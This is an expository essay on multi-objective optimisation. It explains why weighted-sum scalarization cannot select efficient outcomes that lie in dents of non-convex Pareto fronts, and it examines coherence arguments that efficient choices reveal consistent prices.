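# Non-convex Pareto fronts and the failure of weighted-sum scalarization

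## Trade-off frontiers, weights and prices

Multi-objective optimisation is the mathematics of choosing when several competing quantities, called objectives, matter. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) describes bridge design as a trade-off between weight, rigidity and stability against failure. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir, where storing more water for irrigation raises the risk of a flood. It is convenient to measure objectives so that more is better, which means putting a minus sign in front of any quantity we want to keep small, such as the bridge's weight.

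An option is Pareto optimal, or efficient, when no other option gives at least as much of every objective and more of at least one. The outcomes of all the efficient options form the Pareto front, or frontier. A front usually contains many outcomes, and efficiency alone is not enough to choose among them. The oldest and simplest way to choose is to multiply each objective by a fixed weight, add the results, and take the option with the highest total. This method is called the weighted sum, or linear scalarization, and *ParetoChat* (2026) credits it to a 1963 paper by Zadeh.

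Weights behave like prices, but someone who trades several goods against each other and never wastes any does not always act as if each good had a price. Whether we can infer such prices, and from them a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number and ranks outcomes by it), depends on the shape of the set of available outcomes.

### Three options

Suppose there are two goods, apples and pears, and only three options. Option A = (10, 0) gives 10 apples and no pears, option B = (0, 10) gives 10 pears and no apples, and option C = (4, 4) gives 4 of each. Nobody can take half of one option and half of another.

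A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, because moving from any one to another means giving up some of one fruit. Going from C to A gains 6 apples and loses 4 pears, going from C to B gains 6 pears and loses 4 apples, and going from A to B trades all 10 apples for 10 pears.

C is in an odd position all the same. The straight line from A to B consists of points whose two coordinates add up to 10, with (5, 5) in the middle. C adds up to only 8, so it lies below the line, and (5, 5) would be better than C in both goods if only somebody offered it. (A coin flip between A and B yields (5, 5) on average, and people disagree about whether an average should count.)

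The attainable set contains every combination of objective values that the available options can produce, here the points A, B and C. De Weer and colleagues call it the image set because it is the result of running every permitted design through the objective functions. A set is convex when it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The set {A, B, C} is not convex, since it contains only the ends of the line from A to B.

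### Weights as exchange rates

Write *w*₁ for the weight on apples and *w*₂ for the weight on pears. The score of an option is *w*₁ times its apples plus *w*₂ times its pears:

| Option | Apples | Pears | Score at weights 1 and 1 | Score at weights 2 and 1 | Score at weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

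Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. Doubling both weights doubles every score and doesn't change the order, so Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, can scale the weights to add up to one without loss of generality.

The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate. With a weight of 2 on apples and 1 on pears, giving up an apple lowers the score by 2 points, and gaining two pears restores it, so the chooser is indifferent between one more apple and two more pears. In general, an apple is worth *w*₁/*w*₂ pears, however many apples the chooser already has. This is a strong assumption, because most people with ten apples and no pears would give up an apple more readily than people with one apple and nine pears.

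Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, describe a weight as the relative importance of its objective. This usual description is a little misleading because a weight also depends on the units of its objective. If we count pears by the dozen instead of individually, we must multiply their weight by twelve to keep every ranking the same, even though pears have not become more important.

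A larger weight also doesn't produce proportionally more of the good. Hayes and colleagues point out that a designer who wants to double a power system's average output cannot simply double the reward for output. The effect is extreme with A, B and C. If the pear weight stays at 1, raising the apple weight from 1.1 to 50 changes nothing, because A scores highest throughout, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 switches the choice from all pears to all apples.

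Suppose an observer knows the menu, sees someone take A, and wants to infer the exchange rates behind the choice. Any rate at which an apple is worth at least one pear would fit, since A is then worth at least as much as B and more than C. Such weights are called supporting prices for A, meaning exchange rates at which A is worth at least as much as every other attainable outcome. They don't require a market. Since a range of rates supports A, a single choice of A shows only that an apple is worth at least one pear.

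A Pareto optimal outcome is supported if some non-negative weights, not all zero, give it the highest weighted sum, and unsupported otherwise. A and B are supported, but C is unsupported because A or B scores higher for any such weights.

### From weights to efficiency, and back

Any attainable outcome that maximizes a weighted sum with all weights positive is Pareto optimal. This direction of the link between weights and efficiency is easy to prove. If the outcome were not Pareto optimal, some other attainable outcome would have at least as much of every objective and more of one, and would therefore have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction.

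The argument works for an attainable set of any shape, but every weight must be positive, as Bachtler also notes. A fourth option with 10 apples and 1 pear would be better than A, but if pears had a weight of zero, the two would tie for first place and the weighted sum would no longer rule A out. If zero weights are allowed, De Weer and colleagues' version of the theorem guarantees only weak efficiency, meaning that no other option gives more of every objective.

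The definition of "supported" allows zero weights because some efficient outcomes need them. Suppose the attainable outcomes form a quarter of a disc, made up of all non-negative amounts of apples and pears whose squares add up to at most 100. The outcome (10, 0), with ten apples and no pears, is efficient. Starting from there, gaining one pear means giving up about a twentieth of an apple, and gaining a tenth of a pear means giving up only about a two-thousandth. As the step shrinks, the amount of apple given up per pear gained approaches zero, so with any positive weight on pears, some small step raises the score. The outcome (10, 0) therefore has the highest score only when the weight on pears is zero.

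Geoffrion's (1968) proper efficiency excludes such outcomes by putting an upper bound on these ratios of gain to loss. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025) recall in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* that a weighted sum whose weights are all positive selects only properly efficient solutions.

Könen and Stiglmayr mainly object that the literature uses several conflicting definitions of "supported", sometimes within a single publication. They call an outcome supported if it is optimal for some all-positive weights, and weakly supported if zero weights are also allowed. Their example has three objectives to be minimized and four outcomes, (2, 9, 1), (3, 6, 1), (8, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1). All four tie on the third objective, so putting all the weight there makes each of them optimal. However, (6, 5, 1) is not optimal for any all-positive weights, because a mixture of (3, 6,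 1) and (8, 3, 1) gives (6, 4.2, 1), which is lower on the second objective and equal on the others.

In *On Supportedness-Promoting Image Space Transformations in Multiobjective Optimization*, Neussel and Stein (2025) use the wider definition, which allows zeros. It is the better one for asking whether prices exist at all, because "unsupported" then means that no prices exist even with zeros allowed. This agrees with Könen and Stiglmayr's use of the word. The choice of definition makes no difference for apples and pears. According to *An adjacency-based algorithm for computing all extreme-supported non-dominated points* (2026), the definitions coincide in two-objective combinatorial problems, whose options are separate items such as routes through a network.

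The converse, that every Pareto optimal outcome has the best weighted sum for some choice of weights, can fail. Inferring "this system has prices" from "this system wastes nothing" requires the converse to hold, at least for the menus the system actually faces. Geometrically, supporting prices are a straight line through the chosen outcome (a plane or hyperplane, with more objectives) that has the whole attainable set on one side. According to *The Multi-Objective Polynomial Optimization* (2021), such a hyperplane may not exist without convexity.

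### What has to be convex

The word "convex" is confusing here because most optimisation papers are about minimising costs, while economists and people who train software by reward mostly maximise benefits. A curve that is harmless for one group can therefore cause problems for the other.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses a test front with the equation *c*₂ = 1 − 0.5*c*₁ − 0.5*c*₁², where both quantities are costs between 0 and 1. The curve runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and bulges away from the origin. At *c*₁ = 0.5 it passes through 0.625, whereas the straight line between its ends passes through 0.5. Because a higher cost is worse, the middle of the curve is in the same position as C. Every point on the curve is efficient, but no weights select any point except the two ends. The paper calls this front concave. If the two quantities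 were benefits instead, the middle of the curve would be better than the straight line, and every point on the curve would be supported.

*Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) calls a front convex when its epigraph, the region on and above the curve, is a convex set. This is the right test when the objectives are minimized, because the worse outcomes then lie above the curve. When the objectives are maximized, the worse outcomes lie below it, so a reader has to know which case applies before drawing conclusions from the phrase "convex front".

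It is safer to test an enlarged set for convexity than to judge by the look of the curve. The enlarged set contains every attainable outcome and every outcome that is worse than some attainable one (economists would say that the chooser can throw goods away). De Weer and colleagues define a convex front this way, for costs, and Neussel and Stein also state their convexity condition on the enlarged set.

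The enlargement can make a non-convex set convex. Suppose the only attainable outcomes are those on the rim of the quarter disc. This arc is not convex, because the straight line between any two of its points leaves it. Adding the worse outcomes fills in the disc, so every point on the rim is supported. Similarly, a dent on the side of the attainable set where all the outcomes are wasteful does not leave any efficient outcome unsupported.

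With a short menu, every option can be supported even if the enlarged set is not convex. If C is replaced by (6, 6), equal weights give 12 to the new option and 10 to A and B, so all three options are supported, although the enlarged set is a staircase. Convexity is therefore sufficient to guarantee supporting prices, but an outcome can have them without it. The difficulty with the original menu is that it has a dent, an efficient outcome below the straight line between two others, and the term "non-convex front" is best kept for that case.

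Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, also uses the term "convex hull" in a way that can mislead. In geometry, the convex hull of a set is the set together with all mixtures of its points. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) follows the custom of its field and uses the term for the set of policies (rules of behaviour) that are optimal under some linear utility function. In this sense, the Pareto front of the three-option menu is A, B and C, and its convex hull is A and B.

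### Wasting nothing, having one exchange rate, having a utility function

Someone who says that an efficient system "must have prices" could mean any of three things:

1. The system wastes nothing. Whatever it chooses is Pareto optimal among the options it had.
2. The system has one exchange rate between any two objectives. Some fixed positive weights make each of its choices the best weighted sum available.
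3. The system has a utility function. Some rule gives every outcome a number, and the system picks the highest number available. The rule can have any shape.

Having one exchange rate is the strongest of these conditions because it implies the others. A weighted sum is itself a utility function, and the proof above shows that maximising it with positive weights gives a Pareto-optimal point. No other implications between the conditions hold in general.

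A utility function need not have a fixed exchange rate. If utility is the number of apples multiplied by the number of pears, A and B score 0 and C scores 16. The chooser takes C and wastes nothing, but how many pears she would give for an apple depends on what she already has. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction with a traveller who cares about time, cost, comfort and reliability. Conventional optimisation is enough if the traveller's preferences are a linear combination of these, but a non-linear formula makes the problem genuinely multi-objective.

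The exchange-rate claim also depends on how the goods are measured. Counting pears by the dozen doesn't affect it, because the weights can be adjusted to compensate, but a nonlinear scale can. If each good is measured by the square root of its amount, C becomes (2, 2) while A and B have about 3.16 of one good and none of the other, so equal weights now select C. Neussel and Stein study such rescalings for costs and determine which can turn unsupported outcomes into supported ones without losing any that were already supported. The claim that C has no supporting prices therefore applies to apples and pears counted one by one, and not necessarily to everything the chooser might value.

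Having a utility function does not rule out waste, either. If utility falls as the number of apples rises, the system will choose B over an option with 10 pears and 3 apples, which is wasteful for anyone who values apples.

A system can make a Pareto-optimal choice from each pair of options it is offered and still have no utility function. For example, it might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. A utility function would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A, which is impossible.

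## The case that efficient choices reveal consistent prices

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, argues that if a chooser does as well as possible at anything, an observer must be able to infer consistent relative values, or prices, from its choices. He applies this argument to human decisions and to what a very advanced AI might look like from outside. Results of this kind are called coherence theorems. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* defines them as theorems on which an agent's behaviour must be viewable as consistent in some respect, or else the agent suffers a penalty. Here the penalty is ending up with less than the chooser could have had.

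### A hospital budget

Yudkowsky's main example comes from an experiment of 2000 on taboo trade-offs. A hospital administrator named Robert can pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that will save a five-year-old, or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Most subjects were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But better equipment saves lives too, so Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, such as these:

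| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liver for one child | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| A new dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |

Robert cares only about the number of lives saved. The claim is that if he saves as many lives as the budget allows, he must behave as if every life had the same dollar price. For example, he might take every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and refuse every option that costs more.

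Suppose no single price per life fits Robert's choices. Then he has paid for one option while refusing another that costs less per life. Say he bought the liver transplant and turned down the dialysis machine. If he bought the machine instead, he would save three lives rather than one and have $900,000 left over, so his original plan did not save as many lives as possible.

The swap always works if Robert can fund any option in part. He saves more lives by moving a dollar from a funded option to an unfunded one with a lower cost per life. At the best allocation no such swap remains, so every funded option costs no more per life than any unfunded one, and any figure between the two groups' costs per life can serve as the price.

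Applying one cutoff price per life saved is equivalent to maximizing a weighted sum. Suppose the two objectives are lives saved and dollars left unspent, with weights of 500,000 per life and 1 per dollar. The highest-scoring bundle contains every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and none that costs more.

Yudkowsky is careful not to overstate this result. Robert doesn't have to want money for its own sake, since a dollar matters to him only because it could have saved lives elsewhere. He also doesn't need to have a price in mind. He may find it taboo to think of one, and just rearrange his choices until he can't see how to save anyone else. The price may not be unique. If he accepts every option under $500,000 per life, rejects every option over $600,000, and has none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well.

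Large options cause more trouble. One might save 100,000 lives for $200 million, which is only $2,000 per life, but Robert cannot afford it. He therefore doesn't take every option below his price, and Yudkowsky limits that part of the claim to options that are "small enough or granular enough". Leftover money is awkward in the same way. Robert may have $4 million left when the next option costs $5 million and would save 15 lives, so he spends the $4 million on saving 8 lives instead. Yudkowsky answers that Robert still acts like someone with a price of $500,000 per life, who buys the best options he can afford at that rate. This is a weaker claim than the original one, because the price no longer settles which options he takes. (With lumpy enough options, an efficient hospital budget may fit no price at all, as a later section shows.)

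### Trading fruit

Robert might not count all lives equally. If he values one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds, he will move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children, and "as many lives as possible" no longer describes what he is doing. Yudkowsky therefore drops the single total and looks for consistency between the goods themselves, using fruit. Alice makes three trades:

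| Trade | Apples per orange | Alice then holds |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 8 apples, 1 orange |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 4 | 0 apples, 3 oranges |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 apples, 2 oranges |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 3 | 5 apples, 1 orange |

She ends up with three fewer apples and has gained nothing in return. No single exchange rate explains her trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

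Yudkowsky extends the claim to any number of fruits. Either some set of relative values fits all of Alice's trades, or she could have rearranged the trades and ended up with more fruit. For example, if an orange is worth 2 apples, a plum half an apple and a strawberry a tenth of an apple, these values explain why she gives 4 strawberries for a plum but refuses to give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. He concedes in a footnote that these are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not a proof.

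There is such a theorem if Alice is willing to make each of her trades any number of times, or any fraction of it. It is a variant of Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. Either there are positive prices at which none of her trades loses value, or some combination of the trades leaves her with less of at least one fruit and more of none. In Alice's case, making the first trade once and the second trade twice leaves her with 4 fewer apples and the same number of oranges.

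The assumption that she will repeat a trade at the same rate is strong. In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) points out that a trader's rates can depend on how much of each fruit she already holds without exposing her to such losses, and he thinks Yudkowsky could have been clearer about this. Take a trader who ranks baskets by the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. With 8 apples and 1 orange, she will give 3 apples for an orange, because the product rises from 8 to 10. With 2 apples and 5 oranges, she will give an orange for 1 apple, because the product rises from 10 to 12. Her rates differ, but every trade raises the product, so no series of trades can leave her with less of one fruit and no more of the other. The trading argument supports a consistent rate for small trades from a given holding. Carlsmith thinks it takes a further step to get from there to a utility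 function over all baskets.

The argument also depends on whether the chooser takes every sure gain or merely avoids losses. Someone who refuses all offers can never lose fruit the way Alice did, but reveals no prices. This distinction is central to Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which is based on conversations with Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents. If you refuse to give 1 mushroom for 1 pepper, you ought to be willing to give 1 pepper for 2 mushrooms, because accepting both offers would leave you one mushroom better off than refusing both. Both speakers agree that taking every sure gain is an extra assumption. Yudkowsky makes it at the start of the hospital case by supposing that Robert saves as many lives as he can.

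### One rate for the whole system

Wentworth's *What's A "Market"?* applies the swap argument to any system with several parts. Bob can use his land to grow 5 tons of apples, 20 tons of bananas, or a proportional mixture. His neighbour can grow 5 tons of apples, 1 ton of bananas, or a proportional mixture. To grow an extra ton of apples, Bob must give up 4 tons of bananas, but his neighbour must give up only 0.2 tons. If Bob grows one ton fewer apples and his neighbour grows one ton more, together they have as many apples as before and 3.8 tons more bananas.

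Whenever two parts of a system have different rates and room to shift, a change of this kind gives more of one good without reducing the other. All parts of an efficient system therefore have the same marginal rate of exchange between any two goals, and Wentworth calls these shared rates prices. They don't require buying or selling. In reply to a commenter, Wentworth says that a central planner who reached an efficient allocation would have implicit prices too. He also treats temperature as a price. Energy moving from a hot body to a cold one raises their total entropy, and the exchange stops when their temperatures are equal.

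Bob's rate is always 4 and his neighbour's is always 0.2, so the two rates can never be equal in the ordinary sense. The two farmers stop shifting production only when one of them has specialised completely. Wentworth explains in a footnote that where a production curve has a corner, we can treat its slope as anything between the slopes on either side, so the price becomes an interval. If the neighbour grows only apples and Bob only bananas, they produce 5 tons of apples and 20 of bananas. If both grow only bananas, they produce 21 tons, and if both grow only apples, they produce 10 tons. Any price from 0.2 to 4 tons of bananas per ton of apples makes the specialised plan worth at least as much as either of these extremes and everything in between.

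Wentworth has also described money and similar resources as a measuring stick of utility. Amounts of money spent on separate decisions add up, and having more money is better, other things being equal. He uses this to answer the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the top score to whatever the system did. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap anchovy pizza for pepperoni, another to swap pepperoni for mushroom, and a third to swap mushroom for anchovy. He has the pizza he started with and three dollars less. He may enjoy swapping, but if he would rather have the money, no utility function over toppings explains his payments. The measuring stick gives the word "prefers" some content, because we can say a chooser prefers one thing to another when it spends resources to get it. But it doesn't give a fixed exchange rate, because dollars add up even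 for someone to whom the ten-thousandth dollar matters less than the first. Wentworth regards it as an open problem how to recognise resources in an unfamiliar system.

### The Armstrong–Nisan theorem

The most exact statement of the view is a theorem that Nisan (2013), in *A fungibility theorem*, credits to Stuart Armstrong. It concerns a set of policies, meaning complete plans of action, and a finite list of values *V*₁, …, *V*ₙ, each of which gives every policy a number. Nisan's examples include your own welfare, your family's welfare and the continued existence of civilisation. The theorem has one condition. For any two policies *p* and *q*, and any fraction *t* between 0 and 1, there must be a policy *r* such that

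*V*ᵢ(*r*) = *t* *V*ᵢ(*p*) + (1 − *t*) *V*ᵢ(*q*) for every *i*.

If the attainable set is convex, every Pareto optimal policy maximises *c*₁*V*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*V*ₙ for some non-negative constants, not all zero. The ratio of two constants is a price, so an hour of your time, for example, should be worth some number of dollars to you. Nisan justifies convexity by allowing a random choice between policies, which a later section examines.

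The intended lesson is practical. If your way of deciding doesn't maximise any such sum, some other policy would give you more of at least one thing you value and less of none. (The commenter Wei Dai objected that the constants may have to change when the options do, a point for the later section on what choices can identify.)

The proof needs only some geometry. The version here is a little shorter than the one in Nisan's *Proof of fungibility theorem*.

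1. Let *K* be the attainable set and *x*\* the Pareto optimal outcome. Let *D* be the set of all outcomes, attainable or not, that are better than *x*\* in every objective. With two objectives, *D* is everything above and to the right of *x*\*.
2. *K* and *D* have no point in common, since such a point would be attainable and better than *x*\*.
3. Both sets are convex. For *K* this is the condition of the theorem. As for *D*, if two outcomes are both better than *x*\* in every objective, so is any mixture of them.
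4. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a hyperplane (a straight line, if there are two objectives) separates any two convex sets that have no point in common. So there are weights *w*, not all zero, and a number *c*, such that the weighted sum is at most *c* everywhere in *K* and at least *c* everywhere in *D*.
5. No weight is negative. If the first weight were negative, we could start from an outcome in *D* and increase its first objective without limit. We would never leave *D*, but the weighted sum would eventually fall below *c*.
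6. The weighted sum of *x*\* is exactly *c*. It is at most *c* because *x*\* belongs to *K*, and it cannot be lower because *D* contains outcomes as close to *x*\* as we like. Nothing in *K* scores higher than *c*, so *x*\* has the best weighted sum available.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a Pareto optimal policy exists, though one does if *K* is closed and bounded.

Carlsmith gives a similar proof using a farmer who wants apples and doesn't know which of two farms he is on. On the normal farm, planting apples yields 10 apples and planting carrots yields none. On the weird farm, planting carrots yields 5 apples and planting apples yields none. The two objectives are the number of apples he gets if the farm is weird (*x*) and if it is normal (*y*). Planting carrots gives (5, 0), planting apples gives (0, 10), and choosing the crop at random gives the points in between. These points all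 lie on the line 2*x* + *y* = 10, so the weights are 2 and 1, or two thirds and one third when scaled to sum to one.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem treats weights on possible worlds as probabilities. Every strategy that no other strategy dominates maximises expected utility for some choice of these probabilities. In economics, the related second welfare theorem shows that any efficient allocation in a suitably convex economy is a market equilibrium at some prices, once wealth is redistributed. Nisan considers the two virtually the same theorem under different interpretations. In *Complete Class*, Demski uses the same type of argument to support utilitarianism, with different people's welfare as the objectives.

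The weights come from the geometry and may not match the chooser's beliefs. If Carlsmith's farmer is 99% sure that his farm is normal, planting carrots brings him 0.05 apples on average, against 9.9 for planting apples. Planting carrots is still efficient because nothing else does as well on the weird farm, but it maximises expected utility only for a farmer with quite different beliefs. Supporting prices likewise show that someone with those prices could have made the choice, but not that the actual chooser had them.

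### Weights of zero

Step 5 of the proof excludes negative weights but not zero weights. On the quarter disc, the all-apples outcome has supporting prices only if pears have a weight of zero. This is a peculiar exchange rate, because no number of pears would make up for a lost apple.

Positive weights therefore miss some efficient outcomes of a convex set, while non-negative weights find them all but may also select wasteful ones. A theorem that Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell published in 1953 nearly characterises the efficient outcomes by showing that each is a limit of outcomes that maximise a sum with positive weights. On the disc, the best point moves down the arc to the all-apples outcome as the weight on pears shrinks to zero. With three or more objectives, however, such a limit may be wasteful. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three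 people where the limit has utilities of 0, 1 and 0 although 0, 1 and 1 is available.

*"Near" weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) closes the gap exactly by maximising weighted sums in rounds, with each round choosing among the outcomes that tied in the previous one. For example, if the feasible set is a unit square with a quarter disc of radius 1 on top, its right-hand edge runs straight up from (1, 0) to (1, 1) before it starts to curve, and (1, 1) is the only efficient point on that straight edge. The first round puts a weight of 1 on apples and 0 on pears, which leaves the whole edge tied. The second round puts positive weight on both fruits and selects (1, 1). In a closed convex set, an outcome is Pareto optimal if and only if it is still a maximiser after some finite series of such rounds, in which each round gives weight to at least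 one objective that had none before and the last gives weight to all of them.

The rounds can also be combined into a single weighted sum if we allow infinitesimal weights, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. This strengthens the case for prices, because an outcome in a convex set is then efficient exactly when it maximises a weighted sum in which some goods may be infinitely cheap compared with others. To allow such weights, Che and colleagues weaken continuity, the axiom that tiny changes in the outcomes should not upset a ranking. With a weight of 1 on apples and an infinitesimal weight on pears, the smallest difference in apples outweighs any difference in pears. Infinitesimal weights are unnecessary if the attainable set is a convex polyhedron, which has flat faces and no curved edges, because every efficient outcome then maximises a weighted sum with positive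 real weights.

### Where the arguments need convexity

Nisan states convexity as a condition, and step 4 of the proof fails without it. For example, if the menu is A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4), the set *D* of points above and to the right of C contains none of the three options. But any line with both A and B on one side also has their midpoint (5, 5) on that side, and (5, 5) is inside *D*. No line can separate the menu from *D*, so the proof yields no weights for C. Che and colleagues also explicitly assume a closed convex set throughout. Their results refine the weights at the edges of such a set and do not cover non-convex sets.

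A commenter suggested to Wentworth that equal rates show Bob and his neighbour have specialised optimally only if marginal returns do not increase, so that doubling the land under apples at most doubles the crop. Wentworth replied, "Correct." This condition is close to requiring that the attainable set be convex, which Wentworth doesn't state. If returns do increase, equal rates can be inefficient. Suppose that doubling the land quadruples the crop, and that a farm planted entirely with one fruit yields 10 tons. Two farms that each divide their land equally between apples and pears produce a total of 5 tons of each fruit. Their marginal rates are equal, at one ton of pears per ton of apples, but if one farm grew only apples and the other only pears, they would produce 10 tons of each.

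A single farm of this kind shows the difference between a marginal rate and a supporting price. If there is only one farm, dividing the land equally is efficient, because any more apples would mean fewer pears. At the marginal rate of one to one, that harvest is worth 5 tons of apples, while planting only apples would yield 10. The rate is correct for very small changes, but it is not a supporting price, because the farm's actual choice is worth less at that rate than an alternative. When the frontier is smooth, Wentworth's argument gives marginal rates whether or not the attainable set is convex, but convexity is needed to guarantee that those rates are supporting prices.

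In the hospital example, the condition that options be "small enough or granular enough" replaces convexity. If Robert can fund any option in part, his attainable set is convex and the swap argument is exact. If he must buy options whole, cancelling one may not free enough money to swap in another that saves more lives per dollar.

Yudkowsky's fruit argument relies on an unstated assumption that Alice can repeat and divide her trades. Her three trades leave her three apples short even without this assumption, but the general claim that a trader without consistent prices must be losing something depends on it. Suppose she has 4 apples and 4 oranges and receives two offers, each of which she can accept only once and in full. She trades 4 apples for 1 orange, then 4 oranges for 12 apples, and ends with 12 apples and 1 orange. The first trade requires an orange to be worth at least 4 apples and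 the second requires it to be worth at most 3, so no price fits both. But her other options were 4 apples and 4 oranges, no apples and 5 oranges, or 16 apples and no oranges, and each would have left her with less of at least one fruit.

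## The case that some efficient choices have no supporting prices

The fruit menu, with A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4), is enough to show that an efficient choice can lack supporting prices. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let the weight on apples be *w* and the weight on pears 1 − *w*, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 1. The scores are then:

- A: 10*w*
- B: 10(1 − *w*)
- C: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

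The scores of A and B add up to 10, so the higher of the two is at least 5. C scores 4 whatever the weights, so it always loses to A or B by at least a point. C would still lose at (4.9, 4.9), and with 5 of each fruit it could at best tie with A and B.

The argument extends to any number of options and objectives. Suppose some mixture of attainable outcomes, which need not be attainable itself, has more of every objective than the outcome *x*. Then the mixture scores higher than *x* under any non-negative weights that are not all zero. The mixture's score is an average of the scores of the outcomes in it, so at least one of those outcomes scores at least as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than *x*. Since this holds for any such weights, *x* is unsupported.

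The converse also holds, so an efficient outcome lacks supporting prices exactly when some mixture has more of every objective. The set of all mixtures is the convex hull of the attainable outcomes, so it is convex. If no mixture has more of every objective than *x*, the proof of the Armstrong–Nisan theorem applies to the hull and gives weights at which *x* scores at least as much as every mixture, including every attainable outcome.

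Supported outcomes lie on the upper boundary of the convex hull, where no mixture offers more of everything. *ParetoChat* correctly says that they lie on the boundary, but an unsupported outcome can also lie on the boundary. The hull of the fruit menu is a triangle with corners A, B and C, so C is on the boundary, but on the side that faces the origin.

### A marginal rate that is not a price

One might blame this result on the shortness of the menu. With a continuous range of options small trades are possible, and Wentworth's argument about equal marginal rates applies. Consider the front

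√*x* + √*y* = 1,

where *x* is the amount of apples and *y* the amount of pears. This is the single farm with increasing returns from the previous section, with 10 tons as the unit. If a share *s* of the land is under apples, the farm produces *s*² apples and (1 − *s*)² pears.

| Share of land under apples | Apples | Pears | Pears lost per extra apple, at the margin | Apples plus pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
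| 0 | 0 | 1 | no finite rate | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All these harvests are efficient. At (¼, ¼) the front has a slope of −1, so the marginal rate is one pear per apple. As we saw, a single-fruit harvest is worth more than this one at that rate.

At equal weights, the even split is the lowest-scoring harvest on the front. The sum of apples and pears is *s*² + (1 − *s*)², which equals ½ + 2(*s* − ½)² and is smallest when *s* is ½. For example, moving from 0.25 to 0.26 apples reduces pears by only about 0.0098, so the sum rises.

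The same thing happens at any other positive weights. The weighted sum along the front is

*w**s*² + (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*)².

The score's slope is zero at *s* = 1 − *w*, the harvest whose marginal rate matches the weights. Its second derivative is 2, so this point is a minimum. The score there is *w*(1 − *w*), which is at most ¼, while the better of the two ends scores at least ½.

This answers the argument from marginal rates. A marginal rate describes only the slope of the front at a point, and that slope can be the same whether the front curves outwards or inwards there.

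An objective's gradient gives the direction in which it increases fastest and the rate of that increase. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that in a smooth problem without constraints, every efficient option has non-negative multipliers, not all zero, for which the gradients, each scaled by its multiplier, sum to zero. The textbook suggests thinking of the multipliers as the weights of a weighted sum. Such weights exist in a dent as well as on a bulge, but they guarantee only that the score is level at the chosen option, not that it is highest there.

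The textbook's example is a rectangular plot of land that should have as much area and as little fencing as possible. The efficient plots are the squares. With equal weights, the score is half the area minus half the perimeter, and the score is level at the 2-by-2 square:

| Plot | Area | Perimeter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 1 by 3 | 3 | 8 | −2.5 |
| 2 by 2 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
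| 3 by 3 | 9 | 12 | −1.5 |

The 2-by-2 square has the highest weighted sum of any plot with a perimeter of 8 but the lowest of any square, which makes it a saddle point. Doubling the sides of a square doubles the fence but quadruples the area, so a large enough square can exceed any score, and the weighted sum has no maximum.

Some outcomes in a dent have a weaker kind of price, which is not a supporting price because it holds only among neighbouring outcomes. Suppose a farm can use one of two methods, one suited to apples and the other to pears, and each method has a front that bulges outwards. The combined front has a dent where the two cross. Near the crossing, an outcome can have the highest weighted sum of everything its own method can produce and still score lower than a distant outcome of the other method. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization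 of compliance and volume* (2026) reports dents of this kind in topology optimisation, which decides where in a structure to put material. A weighted-sum search can still find outcomes in these dents if it stops at a local optimum, meaning an option that scores higher than its neighbours, or if it accepts any point where the score is level.

### The jump between extremes

*Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter on engineering design, represents a weighted sum as a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Optimising means moving the line as far as possible while it still touches the front. When more is better, the line moves away from the origin, and the last attainable outcome it touches is the choice.

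On a front that bulges outwards, the point of contact moves smoothly as *w* changes. If the front is the rim of a quarter disc with radius 10, raising *w* from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the choice from about 6.9 apples and 7.2 pears to 7.2 apples and 6.9 pears. On the square-root front, the same change switches the choice from all pears to all apples. At *w* = ½, the line touches both ends and passes above everything in between. If only the middle of a front is dented, the choice moves smoothly up to the edge of the dent and then jumps to the other side.

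A designer who tunes weights by trial and error will never get a harvest with both apples and pears. If he gets only pears, he will raise the weight on apples, and at some point he will get only apples, however finely he adjusts the weight.

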